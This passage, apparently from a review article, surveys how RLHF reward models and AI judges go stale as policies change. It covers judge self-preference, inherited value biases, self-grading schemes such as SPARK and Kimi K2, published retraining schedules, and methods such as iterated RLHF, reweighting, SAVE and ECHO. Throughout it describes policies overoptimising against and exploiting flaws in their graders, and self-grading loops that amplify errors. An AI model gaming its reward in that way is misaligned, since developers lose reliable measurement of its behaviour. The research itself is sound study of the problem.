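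Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged. The partial correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice questions and the smaller Qwen model 41%. The researchers note that this correlation does not establish a cause.

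This kind of favouritism does more harm in comparing models than in training them. During reinforcement learning, every answer comes from the same policy, so a bonus for the policy's general style raises all the scores without changing their ranking. But a false belief that the reward model shares with the policy does change the ranking, because an answer that repeats the belief scores higher than one that corrects it.

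An older copy may also underrate a successor that is more accurate than itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used each model's own answers as the marking key for other models. Judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company or family, because a wrong answer counted as correct when the judge had given the same one. They underrated more accurate models, whose correct answers often differed from the judge's. A reward model doesn't use an explicit key, but if it favours answers that match its own, it could penalise a successor's correct answers.

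Using another company's model reduces the overlap in errors but doesn't remove it. Goel and colleagues compared the errors of 130 models with those of similarly accurate models from other developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The correlations were stronger among the most accurate judges, even across companies. At a correlation of 0.21, averaging ten judges' verdicts reduces random error only about as much as averaging three or four independent verdicts.

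### Inherited values

A reward model also inherits preferences from its base model that its labels may not cover. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier research had found that a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Christian and colleagues found the same broad pattern in ten leading reward models, with those built on Llama favouring words about individual achievement more and those built on Gemma favouring words about relationships more.

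They then trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, and even that many did not close the gap between reward models based on Qwen and those based on Llama or Gemma. These tests used one-word answers and focused on two kinds of value, so they are little evidence of how often the inherited preference would change a verdict on a long answer.

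*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) reported a more reassuring result for a different bias, in which text placed before the input shifts the reward model's preference. Each base model started with its own pattern of bias, but training on the same data made the reward models' patterns much alike. Whether an inherited bias survives may depend on how relevant the preference pairs are to it.

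A grader copied from the policy won't correct a bias they share unless the labels do. A grader from another model family could pull the policy towards a different bias, which may be no closer to what the labellers wanted.

### What a new copy costs

A reward model as large as the policy doubles the parameters the developer has to keep in memory, counting only those two networks. A 6-billion-parameter reward model adds about 3% to a 175-billion-parameter policy. The smaller reward model also scores answers faster, which matters when reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer.

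The developer can train each new reward model on the old preference pairs, so it doesn't have to pay for all the labels again. Meta had more than 1.4 million comparisons of its own by the end of the Llama 2 project. But the old pairs don't include the new policy's answers, and Meta collected new pairs as its chat model changed. The developer also has to recalibrate any fixed score threshold.

### One model as both policy and grader

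A developer can avoid the separate copy by training one model to both answer questions and judge the answers. *SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics questions with known answers, using some models that handled only text and others that also accepted images.

The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a program gives 1 to each answer that matches the known solution and 0 to the rest. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

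Most methods then discard the answers. SPARK turns them into judging exercises, with the program's marks as labels. The model decides whether an answer is correct, picks the better of two, or corrects a wrong one. The exercises use the model's latest answers, so its practice in judging keeps up with changes in its style. The researchers estimate that reinforcement learning with a separate reward model needs about twice as much GPU capacity as SPARK.

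The table gives average scores for a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts images, on seven mathematics benchmarks and four measures of judging.

| Training | Mathematics | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 49.1 | 42.0 |
| Answering only | 55.2 | 50.0 |
| Judging only | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Both | 56.5 | 52.7 |
| SPARK | 58.8 | 54.1 |

With a 32-billion-parameter model, SPARK raised the mathematics score from 57.2 to 65.0 and the judging score from 58.0 to 61.0. Training on both tasks worked better than training on either one alone, so in this case improving one skill didn't harm the other.

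The comparison with answering-only training probably overstates SPARK's advantage, because SPARK judges its own answer at test time and tries again if it finds a mistake. Adding the same loop to the model trained only to answer raised its mathematics score to 56.6 and cut SPARK's lead from 3.6 points to 2.2. The loop lowered the untrained model's score from 49.1 to 39.9, because that model often misjudged its answers.

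Liu and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which better judging improves the rewards that train the policy. In their procedure, however, the reward always comes from the program that checks the answer, never from the model's own verdicts. Better judging can therefore improve answers only indirectly, through the parameters the two tasks share. SPARK is evidence that one model can learn both tasks from an outside check, but it does not test whether a model can safely train on its own verdicts.

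Sharing parameters can also hurt performance. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trained models to predict a program's output and used the predictions to choose among candidate solutions. A dedicated verifier built from Qwen2.5-7B, checking solutions from a separately trained copy of the same model, did better than one model that both wrote and checked solutions. The paper suggests that combining these roles is especially hard for models with limited capacity. A verifier built from a different model also chose among Qwen3-4B's solutions almost as well as actually running the tests did.

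Without an outside check, a model that grades its own answers could reinforce its own errors. Suppose it gives the wrong closing date for the railway station in 80% of its answers, and marks that date as correct because it makes the same mistake when grading. Rewarding the answers it approves would push the 80% towards 100%, while the scores it gave itself rose steadily. SPARK's program would mark those answers wrong only if someone had supplied the correct date.

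## How often do developers retrain their graders?

Developers have published few schedules for retraining their graders. In 2022, Anthropic described roughly weekly updates, and in 2025, Moonshot AI described continuous updates during training of its Kimi K2 model. Most other public disclosures give the number of training rounds but not their dates.

A developer can update a grader during a training run, between rounds of training the same model, or when moving to a new generation of model. Developers who do one of these don't necessarily do the others. For example, Anthropic trained new reward models between rounds but left each one unchanged while a policy trained against it.

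### Weekly rounds in 2022 and 2023

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a 52-billion-parameter assistant. Crowdworkers talked to the models and chose the better of two answers at each turn. In the last phase of the project, Anthropic gave the crowdworkers its best current policy to talk to and added the new comparisons to the old ones. It then trained new reward models on the combined data, trained new policies against those reward models, and repeated the process.

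The paper's abstract gives the schedule as weekly, but the body gives it as roughly weekly over about five weeks. That suggests about five updates within one project, which is little evidence of what Anthropic did afterwards.

Bai and colleagues adopted this cycle because their reward models became less reliable at high scores, where they had little training data. A policy trained to score highly produces answers in that range, so comparing its answers supplies the missing data. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's answers more alike. To keep the new data varied, Anthropic collected answers from several policies at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training.

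The weekly updates added 22,000 of the project's 118,000 helpfulness comparisons but none of its 44,000 harmfulness comparisons, which all came from earlier models. The data for a reward model trained in the final week therefore included advice from recent policies, but not their responses to crowdworkers trying to provoke harmful answers.

Meta also collected human comparisons every week for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. It warned that a reward model can lose accuracy quickly as the chat model's answers change, so it gathered new comparisons on the latest version before each round of tuning. The 14 weekly batches went into only five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, an average of nearly three batches per version.

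Both companies added new comparisons to the old ones instead of replacing them. Meta also kept public preference data collected on other developers' models, because it saw no harm in doing so and thought the data might make the reward model harder to exploit. The third version of Meta's policy, trained only on answers sampled from the second, got worse at writing rhyming poems. From then on, Meta also trained the policy on the best answers from all earlier versions, which fixed the problem.

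### Why the interval was a week

The weekly schedule probably has more to do with how companies buy data than with how fast graders go out of date. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as six weeks of weekly deliveries. The developer uses the first batches to settle the instructions and throws away a larger share of them. It hopes the data will improve its model by the fourth or fifth week. Vendors schedule their workers weeks ahead, especially for mathematics and coding, so a developer whose new model is late can't always postpone the labelling. It may have to collect comparisons on an older model that it no longer wants to improve.

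Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, gave a similar explanation in 2024, saying that developers train in rounds because the data arrive in batches and because several small training runs are less risky than one large run at the end. It counted five rounds of preference training for Llama 2, six for Llama 3.1 and four for Nvidia's Nemotron 340B. It added that nobody knew whether the number of useful rounds had a limit.

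Cost also limits how often a developer can retrain a grader on new human labels. Lambert puts a small contract at about $500,000. The newsletter estimated, partly from rumours, that Meta had spent at least $10 million to $20 million on preference data for a final model, not counting experiments.

### What developers have disclosed

The table gives the schedules for five models. The Llama 3 entry comes from a slide survey by Lambert and Timbers, *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026). The Kimi entries come from Moonshot AI, which describes K2 on its Kimi website and K2.5 in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026).

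| Developer and model | Date | Kind of grader | When refreshed | On whose answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early assistant | 2022 | Reward models trained on human comparisons | Roughly weekly for about five weeks | Several recent policies, pooled with older data |
| Meta, Llama 2 | 2023 | Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety | As weekly batches arrived; five policy versions | Latest chat models, pooled with older and public data |
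| Meta, Llama 3 | 2024 | Reward model used to filter answers | Six training rounds; the survey gives no dates | Best models of one round start the next |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 | 2025 | The model itself, judging against rubrics | Continuously during reinforcement learning | Current policy, on tasks with checkable answers |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | Generative reward models (AI judges) with several rubrics | Not stated in its account of reinforcement learning | Not stated in its account of reinforcement learning |

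For Llama 3, Lambert and Timbers list a reward model as the first step of each of the six rounds, but this doesn't establish that Meta trained a new one each time.

Their survey covers more than ten models, including ones from DeepSeek, Xiaomi (MiMo), Nvidia and Z.ai (GLM). It gives the order of each model's training stages but no interval in days or weeks for retraining a grader. A short survey would leave out these intervals even if developers had published them, so their absence is only weak evidence that developers haven't.

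Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and writes that as of 2026 no developer of an open model has released all its human preference data along with its collection methods. It is also unknown how the latest models divide their training between human and AI preferences. He adds that the need for on-policy data is poorly documented, and he infers it partly from early reports such as Anthropic's and Meta's.

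### Updates during a training run

Kimi K2 has the shortest interval in the table. For tasks without a checkable answer, such as writing a research report, the model graded its own answers by comparing them in pairs against rubrics (written lists of criteria), and the results became the training reward. Some criteria came from Moonshot's general values for the assistant, some were meant to prevent reward hacking, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of request.

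Moonshot updated the critic using tasks a program could check, such as mathematics problems. The program marked the policy's answers, and the critic trained on the marked answers and then judged essays and advice. Moonshot says that because the answers always came from the current policy, the critic's accuracy on the latest version kept improving.

SPARK also turns marked answers into judging exercises, but its rewards always came from the checking program, while K2's reward included its own verdicts. Moonshot's approach therefore depends more on judging skill transferring from checkable tasks to open-ended ones. A critic that has seen many of the policy's wrong proofs should get better at spotting new ones. It is less clear why that would teach it to notice that the policy's stories have become repetitive, since no program labels the stories.

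Moonshot also doesn't say how many training steps passed between updates, so "continuously" could mean every step or every few hundred. Like *Kimi K2*, *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains a critic alongside an agent, and the critic's advice became more useful late in training.

Researchers commonly keep the grader fixed for the whole run. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates only the policy, which makes the effects of different judges easier to compare. Because this choice serves experimental control, it is weak evidence of what developers do with their products.

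### From one generation to the next

Developers have disclosed least about what happens to a grader when a new model generation replaces the old one. Release dates show how long a grader has before a successor model arrives. According to Lambert and Timbers, DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, R1 in January 2025, V3.1 in August, V3.2 in December and V4 in April 2026. A grader built on V3's answers and never updated would have been used on four later models within 16 months. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025 and K2.5 early in 2026, and *Kimi K3* (2026) followed in July.

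In one disclosed case, Moonshot used an older model, K2, to grade its successor, K2.5. Moonshot built K2.5 from a late checkpoint of K2's base model and added the ability to read images. K2 judged K2.5's answers to some synthetic visual puzzles. K2 couldn't take images when Moonshot released it, so it probably judged the written answers without seeing the puzzles. That can work if the judge has a reference solution, but Moonshot doesn't say whether K2 had one or report how accurate K2's verdicts were.

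Developers can also carry a grader forward by reusing preference data. In the one published account of an attempt, Lambert writes in Interconnects that his former team at Hugging Face tried to transfer preference data from one model to another and failed. The data came from a small paid contract and he gives no figures, so the failure could have had other causes.

### When the reward needs no retraining

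Developers have also moved much of their training to rewards that don't go out of date. In November 2024, Tülu 3, an open model, finished its training with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Two months later, DeepSeek made this kind of training central to R1. For K2.5, Moonshot used fixed rules wherever a task had a verifiable solution. On counting tasks, for example, the reward depended on how far the model's number was from the true one.

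The problems can go out of date, however. K2.5's training algorithm, like SPARK's, subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each answer's reward. If a more capable successor gets the whole group right, every answer gets a reward of 0, so the successor learns nothing about correctness from that problem. For K2, Moonshot kept only problems of moderate difficulty, judged by how often the model solved them before reinforcement learning. A developer using checkable rewards therefore has to replace the problems as the policy improves, even though the grader can stay the same.

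Checkable rewards haven't replaced AI judges either. For K2.5, Moonshot added generative reward models on top of the verified rewards, including for coding and search agents. These reward models score qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and the appearance of the output. A program can confirm that a web page loads, but an AI judge still scores how good it looks, and that part of the reward can go out of date.

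Some 2026 recipes also change which model needs refreshing. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which Lambert and Timbers trace to Xiaomi's MiMo Flash V2 in January 2026, the developer first trains several specialist models as teachers, such as one for mathematics and one for code. A single student model then writes its own answers, and the developer compares its probabilities at each token with those of the relevant teacher. If the student gives the next token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.2, the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 1.39, and training pushes the student towards the teacher.

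This last stage needs no reward model, because the teachers' probabilities serve as the grades. The old problem remains in training the teachers, where each specialist may have its own grader, retrained on its own schedule. Nvidia ran the process twice for Nemotron 3 Ultra and updated the teachers between passes, which amounts to a grader refresh in which the graders are the teachers.

### Judges that developers swap or rewrite

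A prompted AI judge with a rubric has no training schedule. When it performs badly, the developer changes the prompt, edits the rubric or switches to another model. Any of these can change the reward as much as retraining would.

Suppose a rubric for medical answers gives 5 points for the correct diagnosis, 3 for listing warning signs and 2 for plain language. An answer with the diagnosis and plain language scores 7, and one with the diagnosis and warning signs scores 8. If the developer raises plain language to 4 points, the first answer scores 9 and ranks higher. The policy will then learn to prefer plain language to warning signs, although the developer has not retrained the grader.

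Switching judges can also change the results of training. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical and scientific questions with each of five AI judges in turn. The choice of judge alone produced a substantial spread in the trained model's scores. Averaging several judges' scores did no better than using the best single judge, but a method that gave more weight to confident judges and left out answers on which the judges disagreed strongly did do better. A developer who switches judges halfway through a project should therefore expect a different policy, whether or not the new judge is more accurate.

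Checking an edited judge takes more work than editing it. According to *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model trained partly with AI judges, experts wrote the rubrics and their preferences were the standard for the rewards. The developers could not repeat the expert review after every change to a judge's prompt, rubric, model or settings, so they screened candidate versions with a test that took less work and measured how well a judge distinguished between answers.

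A judge can give the same answer a different score each time it grades it, and this noise makes its scores look more informative than they are. Suppose a judge's scores for a group of answers have a variance of 0.10, and repeated scores of the same answer have a variance of 0.04. Then about 60% of the variance reflects stable differences between answers. If a rewritten prompt raises the noise to 0.08 but leaves the total at 0.10, that share falls to 20%, and the rest is noise.

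A screen like this can reject a judge that scores at random but not one that consistently prefers the wrong answer, so it doesn't replace the expert review. A developer that edits its judge every week may therefore be using a grader that experts last checked several versions ago.

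## What does retraining fix, and what does it leave?

Retraining a reward model on the current policy's answers removes much of the overoptimisation that builds up against a fixed grader. In the most systematic experiment, the benefit shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. New labels for every round are expensive, so researchers have also tried adapting graders without them. Some of these methods train a grader on its own verdicts, so nothing corrects its mistakes.

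### The algorithm and its choices

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* describes the repeated RLHF cycle as an algorithm that starts with a policy fine-tuned on example answers. Each round uses pairs of answers from the latest policy, and the developer trains every new reward model from the same starting checkpoint.

The algorithm leaves three choices open, one of which is which preference pairs to train on. The developer can keep all of them, use only the latest round's, or sample equally from every round so that the total stays fixed. With 1,000 new pairs a round, the fourth reward model would train on 4,000 pairs in the first case and 1,000 in the other two. Keeping all the pairs means each round takes more compute than the last.

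By the fourth round the developer also has four reward models. It can use only the newest, or score each answer with all four and take the average or the lowest score. If the four scores are 2.0, 1.5, 1.8 and −0.5, the average is 1.2 and the lowest is −0.5. Taking the lowest guards against an answer that exploits a flaw in some of the reward models but not all. Scoring every answer four times is slow, so the developer can instead average the parameters of the four networks into a single reward model.

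The last choice is where the policy starts. It can go back to the original fine-tuned policy, continue from the latest one, or start somewhere in between:

start(k) = (1 − η) · start(k−1) + η · policy(k−1)

start(k) is the policy's parameters at the beginning of round k, and policy(k−1) is its parameters at the end of the previous round. If η is 1, the policy continues from where it stopped, and if η is 0.5, it starts halfway between the previous round's initial and final parameters.

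### What four rounds achieved

The researchers tested these choices with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 million and 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the labels in place of people, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. In each round, the researchers collected preferences on 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public set of chatbot requests, and they scored the policies on 2,000 held-out instructions. They ran four rounds per method and repeated each method with eight random seeds, except for one configuration that they ran four times.

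The researchers set a very weak KL penalty of 0.0001, so a policy that had moved 200 units of KL divergence lost only 0.02 points of reward. This let the policies move far enough to overoptimise. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even beyond that point, whichever pairs the researchers had kept.

Keeping all the pairs worked best, mainly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Sampling from every round came next, slightly ahead of using only the latest pairs. The order had been the same in the second round.

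These comparisons only partly separate the effect of newer answers from the effect of more data. The reward models trained on sampled or latest-only pairs had no more data than the first round's reward model, so their improvement came from newer answers. The extra gain from keeping all the pairs could come from quantity alone, because a reward model trained on only 1,000 pairs would probably improve a lot with any additional data. The experiment did not include a control with 4,000 pairs from the original policy, which would have settled this.

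Combining reward models helped less. With 70 million parameters, neither averaging their scores nor averaging their weights clearly beat using the newest reward model alone. With 160 million, by the fourth round, averaging the scores or taking the lowest did nearly as well as keeping all the pairs. Larger reward models also generally did better.

The most dramatic failures came from the choice of starting policy. Restarting from the original policy was most reliable. Policies that continued from the latest version overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a point between the two gave steady improvement on average, but it could not rescue the runs that had gone badly wrong. A better reward model may not repair a policy that the previous one damaged. The researchers link the failure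 to a loss of variety in the policy's answers, which leaves reinforcement learning with few alternatives to reward.

The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round of retraining, but the gains levelled off after the third. The researchers also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because an average can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, which influence training most. In every round the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence, most rapidly in the first. Retraining made the reward model reliable over a wider range, but not everywhere.

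The policy had 410 million parameters in every round, so the experiment tests repeated rounds of training, not new generations of models. In the best configuration, the policy restarted each round from its original checkpoint, which had written the first round's pairs. The old pairs therefore described answers that the policy still gave early in each round. A successor built on a new base model may never write such answers, so keeping old pairs could be much less useful.

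The gold model also had about 17 times as many parameters as the policy, and its labels were correct by definition, so the experiment didn't test a policy more capable than its labeller. Retraining corrected the proxy because the labels were right. The results don't show what happens when labellers miss the new policy's mistakes.

### Reweighting old pairs

Labels are the main expense in each round. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed a way to retrain without collecting any. Their method reuses the original pairs but counts a pair more heavily if the current policy would be likely to write its two answers. The weight of a pair is:

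w = [ π_now(y1|x) · π_now(y2|x) ] / [ π_old(y1|x) · π_old(y2|x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y1 and y2 are the two answers, π_old is the policy that wrote them and π_now is the current policy. If the current policy is three times as likely to write the first answer and half as likely to write the second, the pair's weight is 1.5. The weight doesn't depend on which answer people preferred, because the method assumes that their preference between two texts is the same whichever policy wrote them. Training then multiplies each pair's penalty by its weight.

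These weights matter because a real reward model can only approximate people's preferences, a condition statisticians call misspecification. It has to give up accuracy on some answers to gain it on others, so it fits the answers most common in training at the expense of rarer ones. A model that could represent preferences exactly would not need the weights, because with enough pairs it would learn the right score for common and rare answers alike.

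Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones after that, and a crude reward model can learn only "longer is better" or "shorter is better". If 90% of the old pairs contain answers under 200 words, it learns that longer is better. That is the best rule it can learn for the old policy, and ten times as many such pairs would not change it. After reinforcement learning, 90% of the policy's answers might exceed 200 words, and the best rule would then be "shorter is better". Reweighting the old pairs to match the new policy gives the long pairs a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9 and the short pairs a weight of 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11, so the long pairs dominate and the reward model learns that shorter is better.

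Ackermann and colleagues prove that, as the number of pairs grows, the weighted reward model approaches the best one available for the current policy, whereas an unweighted one generally does not, even with unlimited data. They do not claim that training against the weighted reward model will produce the best possible policy. Their upper bound on the error grows in proportion to the largest weight, so if that weight rises from 1 to 10, the developer needs roughly 100 times as many pairs for the same guarantee.

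For language models, the weights quickly become very large. If a policy has made each of an answer's 100 tokens 5% more likely, it has made the whole answer about 130 times as likely, and a pair of such answers gets a weight of about 17,000. To keep a handful of pairs from dominating, the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 17,000 into 1.01. The correction in their language-model experiments was therefore far weaker than the original formula would make it.

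In the full method, the policy also continues from its current state each time the reward model is retrained, and the KL penalty measures distance from that state instead of from the original policy. This is meant to keep the policy close to where the retrained reward model is expected to be accurate.

The researchers tested this with 278,496 pairs and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. The table gives the percentage of answers that the gold model scored higher than a reference answer. Both columns use the same labels.

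| Task and policy | Standard training, fixed reward model | Three rounds with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The gains are large on summaries and small on chat. With GPT-4.1 nano as the labeller and final judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Later rounds added less, as in the iterated RLHF experiment. In a single run with Pythia 1B, the win rate was 71.7% after three rounds, 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five. Three rounds took about 19% longer than standard training.

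It is less clear that the reweighting caused these gains. In one test the researchers kept the original reward model and only moved the reference point of the KL penalty, which raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three, so moving the reference point accounts for about nine-tenths of the two-round improvement and two-thirds of the three-round improvement. These were single runs, and win rates in the main comparison varied by 2 or 3 points between seeds, so the two-round version's 1.1-point advantage could be chance. The three-round version's 4.2-point advantage is less likely to be.

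Another test varied the flattening power from 0.001 to 0.03. Every setting beat standard training, but win rates ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% with no trend, even though the correction is much stronger at 0.03. This too suggests that much of the benefit comes from letting the policy move in stages. Weakening the KL penalty alone did not match the full method. The clearest support for the theory comes from a toy problem with a tiny reward model and unflattened weights, where three rounds of reweighting brought the policy close to the optimum while standard training stalled.

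These results seem to conflict with the finding that policies should restart from the original checkpoint, because here the policy always continued from the latest one. The likely explanation is that Ackermann and colleagues' policies had overoptimised much less by the time the reward model was retrained, since most of them were trained with a KL penalty of 0.05 and the study had far more preference pairs.

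A developer moving to a new model generation would face two obstacles. The method needs the old policy's probability for every answer, which a developer may not have for pairs collected on several models or bought from elsewhere. It also needs old pairs that resemble the new policy's answers. If only one in 100,000 of the old model's attempts at a hard proof succeeded, a set of 278,496 pairs might contain a few successes or none, and reweighting can't supply missing examples.

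### A reward model that learns from its own scores

In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) collect new answers from the current policy. Their method, SAVE, uses the reward model itself to label them.

SAVE gives the reward model a second output, called the anchor, which predicts from the prompt alone the average score that the current policy's answers will get. During training, the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. SAVE then trains the reward model to raise scores above the anchor and lower those below it, and the policy trains on the updated scores. At first SAVE uses only answers that score at least 1.1 points away from the anchor, on the theory that the reward model is more often right about clear cases. This minimum falls to zero halfway through training.

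The anchor can keep the reward model from being trained to prefer one correct answer over another. In an example from the paper, a prompt asked for the topic of a passage, and the reward model scored two correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", at 7.469 and 7.719. A simpler method that treats the highest-scoring answer as better than the lowest-scoring one would train the reward model to widen this meaningless gap. SAVE counted both answers as good because they scored above the anchor of 5.375.

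Wang and colleagues argue that the policy is a good source of training data because optimisation moves it towards answers that the reward model overrates, and those are the answers the reward model most needs training on.

The SAVE paper proves a version of this claim under three conditions: a step of policy training must increase the reward model's average squared error on the policy's answers, SAVE's training loss must rise when that error rises, and the KL penalty must not cancel the effect. The first condition is close to the conclusion, so the proof adds little to the intuition.

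The second condition is doubtful, because the loss depends only on the reward model's own scores. If the anchor is 5, an answer that scores 5.5 adds 0.47 to the loss, while an answer that scores 8 adds 0.05, whether or not it deserves an 8. A confident error therefore produces a smaller loss than a correct score close to the anchor. The policy may well find answers that the reward model overrates, but SAVE cannot identify them as overrated.

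Wang and colleagues tested an already strong 3-billion-parameter reward model on six benchmarks of labelled answer pairs, before and after SAVE. The table gives the results with Qwen3-4B as the policy. In the frozen-policy control, the reward model still learned from the policy's answers, but the policy did not change.

| Reward model | Average of six benchmarks | JudgeBench only |
|---|---|---|
| Before SAVE | 76.0 | 69.2 |
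| More training on old preference pairs | 76.4 | 70.0 |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.5 | 68.3 |
| SAVE | 77.3 | 71.4 |
| SAVE with the group's average score as the anchor | 68.6 | 60.9 |

SAVE improved the average by 1.3 points, but it gained 0.5 points even with a frozen policy. The remaining 0.8 points are the evidence that a changing policy supplies better data, but about two-thirds of them come from JudgeBench alone. With Qwen2.5-3B as the policy, training the policy added only 0.3 points. Differences this small could be noise, and more training on the old pairs did almost as well as SAVE with a frozen policy.

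The benchmarks test general accuracy on a fixed set of answers, so a reward model could improve on them without getting better at grading the answers its policy now gives, which is what SAVE is meant to fix. A more relevant test is whether SAVE trains better policies. On AlpacaEval 2, a judge compares a policy's answers with those of GPT-5.2 and corrects for length. Standard training gave Qwen3-4B a win rate of 51.7% on this benchmark, and training alongside SAVE gave 53.3%. A fresh copy of the policy trained with the finished reward model reached 54.2%, so the improvement carried over to a new run. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, standard training lowered the win rate from 31.9% to 30.2%, while the fresh copy reached 33.9%. GPT-4.1-mini judged both benchmarks, and no people rated the answers.

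### Critics and reward models that train alongside the policy

Another group of methods updates the evaluator and the policy together and takes its labels from a source that neither of them controls. ECHO, the method in *No More Stale Feedback*, trains a critic that gives written advice to an agent. The agent attempts a task, such as buying a product on a simulated shopping site, and the task's official scoring program scores the attempt. The critic reads the attempt and its score and writes eight separate diagnoses. The agent then tries again with each diagnosis, and the critic earns a reward that depends on the improvement:

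critic's reward = log( (1.1 − score before) / (1.1 − score after) )

Scores run from 0 to 1. Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns the critic 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. The formula gives more credit for improvements near the top because the last flaws in a good attempt are harder to find.

The researchers checked whether an agent's mistakes change during training. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the cause of each failure from the early, middle and late stages of training, then mapped the descriptions so that similar ones were close together. On the shopping and web-search tasks, the main clusters moved substantially between stages. On the household and science tasks, clusters from different stages partly overlapped, so some kinds of mistake persisted.

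The critic needed training to be useful. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, the average score over four tasks was 77.9 with ECHO, 69.5 with a frozen critic and 70.6 with no critic. (The paper reports an average loss of 9.25 points from freezing, but its scores for the four tasks give 8.3.) The largest loss was on science tasks, where the score fell from 82.9 to 68.6. With Qwen2.5-7B, freezing the critic lowered the average score by 6.0 points and again left the agent slightly worse off than having no critic. However, the critic appears to have been frozen for the whole run and so never trained to give advice, which means the comparison can't separate the harm from an outdated critic from the harm from an untrained one.

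*Cooper* (2025) applies a similar idea to a reward model, which, unlike ECHO's critic, sets the policy's reward. Cooper works on questions with known answers, where a simple rule can confirm that an answer matches. Such a rule may reject a correct answer in an unusual format, but it rarely accepts a wrong one. Cooper therefore builds new preference pairs with an accepted answer as the preferred one and a wrong answer as the other, and keeps training the reward model on these pairs while the policy trains.

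*Mutual-Taught* (2025) has no such check. It first trains the policy with the current reward model. It then pairs the policy's answers from before and after that training, labels the later answer as better, and trains the reward model on these pairs. The labels are right to the extent that the policy really improved, but the policy was trained on the reward model's own judgments of which answers are better.

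### When the grader and the policy drift together

The methods differ most in what can correct the grader once training has begun.

| Method | How the evaluator adapts | Outside truth during training |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated RLHF | Trains on new pairs each round | New labels, from people or a gold model |
| Reweighting, by Ackermann and colleagues | Counts relevant old pairs more heavily | The original labels |
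| ECHO | Learns which advice raises scores | The task's scoring program |
| Cooper | Trains on pairs built from checked answers | Known answers |
| SAVE | Sharpens its own verdicts on new answers | None |
| Mutual-Taught | Treats a later policy's answers as better | None |

SAVE and Mutual-Taught both start with a reward model trained on labelled pairs. After that, however, errors can pass back and forth between the reward model and the policy, much as they can persist within a single model that grades its own answers. If the reward model slightly overrates confident summaries, policy training makes them more common. Retraining the reward model on its own scores, or on the assumption that newer answers are better, then strengthens the bias.

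Majority voting among the policy's own answers can go wrong in a similar way. Ackermann and colleagues compared their method with RLP-SPG, an earlier method that samples ten answers to each prompt and groups those that mean the same thing. If the largest group has enough members, RLP-SPG creates a new preference pair by marking an answer from that group as preferred and an answer from another group as rejected. This works when the policy is usually right. But if six of the ten answers make the same false claim, the reward model learns to prefer that claim, and the policy then repeats it more often.

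On summaries with Pythia 1B, RLP-SPG averaged a win rate of 57.1%, below the 62.9% of standard training with an unchanged reward model. Its results also varied more between seeds, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points, compared with 2.7 for standard training. This variation is consistent with RLP-SPG amplifying the policy's initial tendencies, although the researchers did not test that explanation. They wrote their own version of RLP-SPG because they found no public code.

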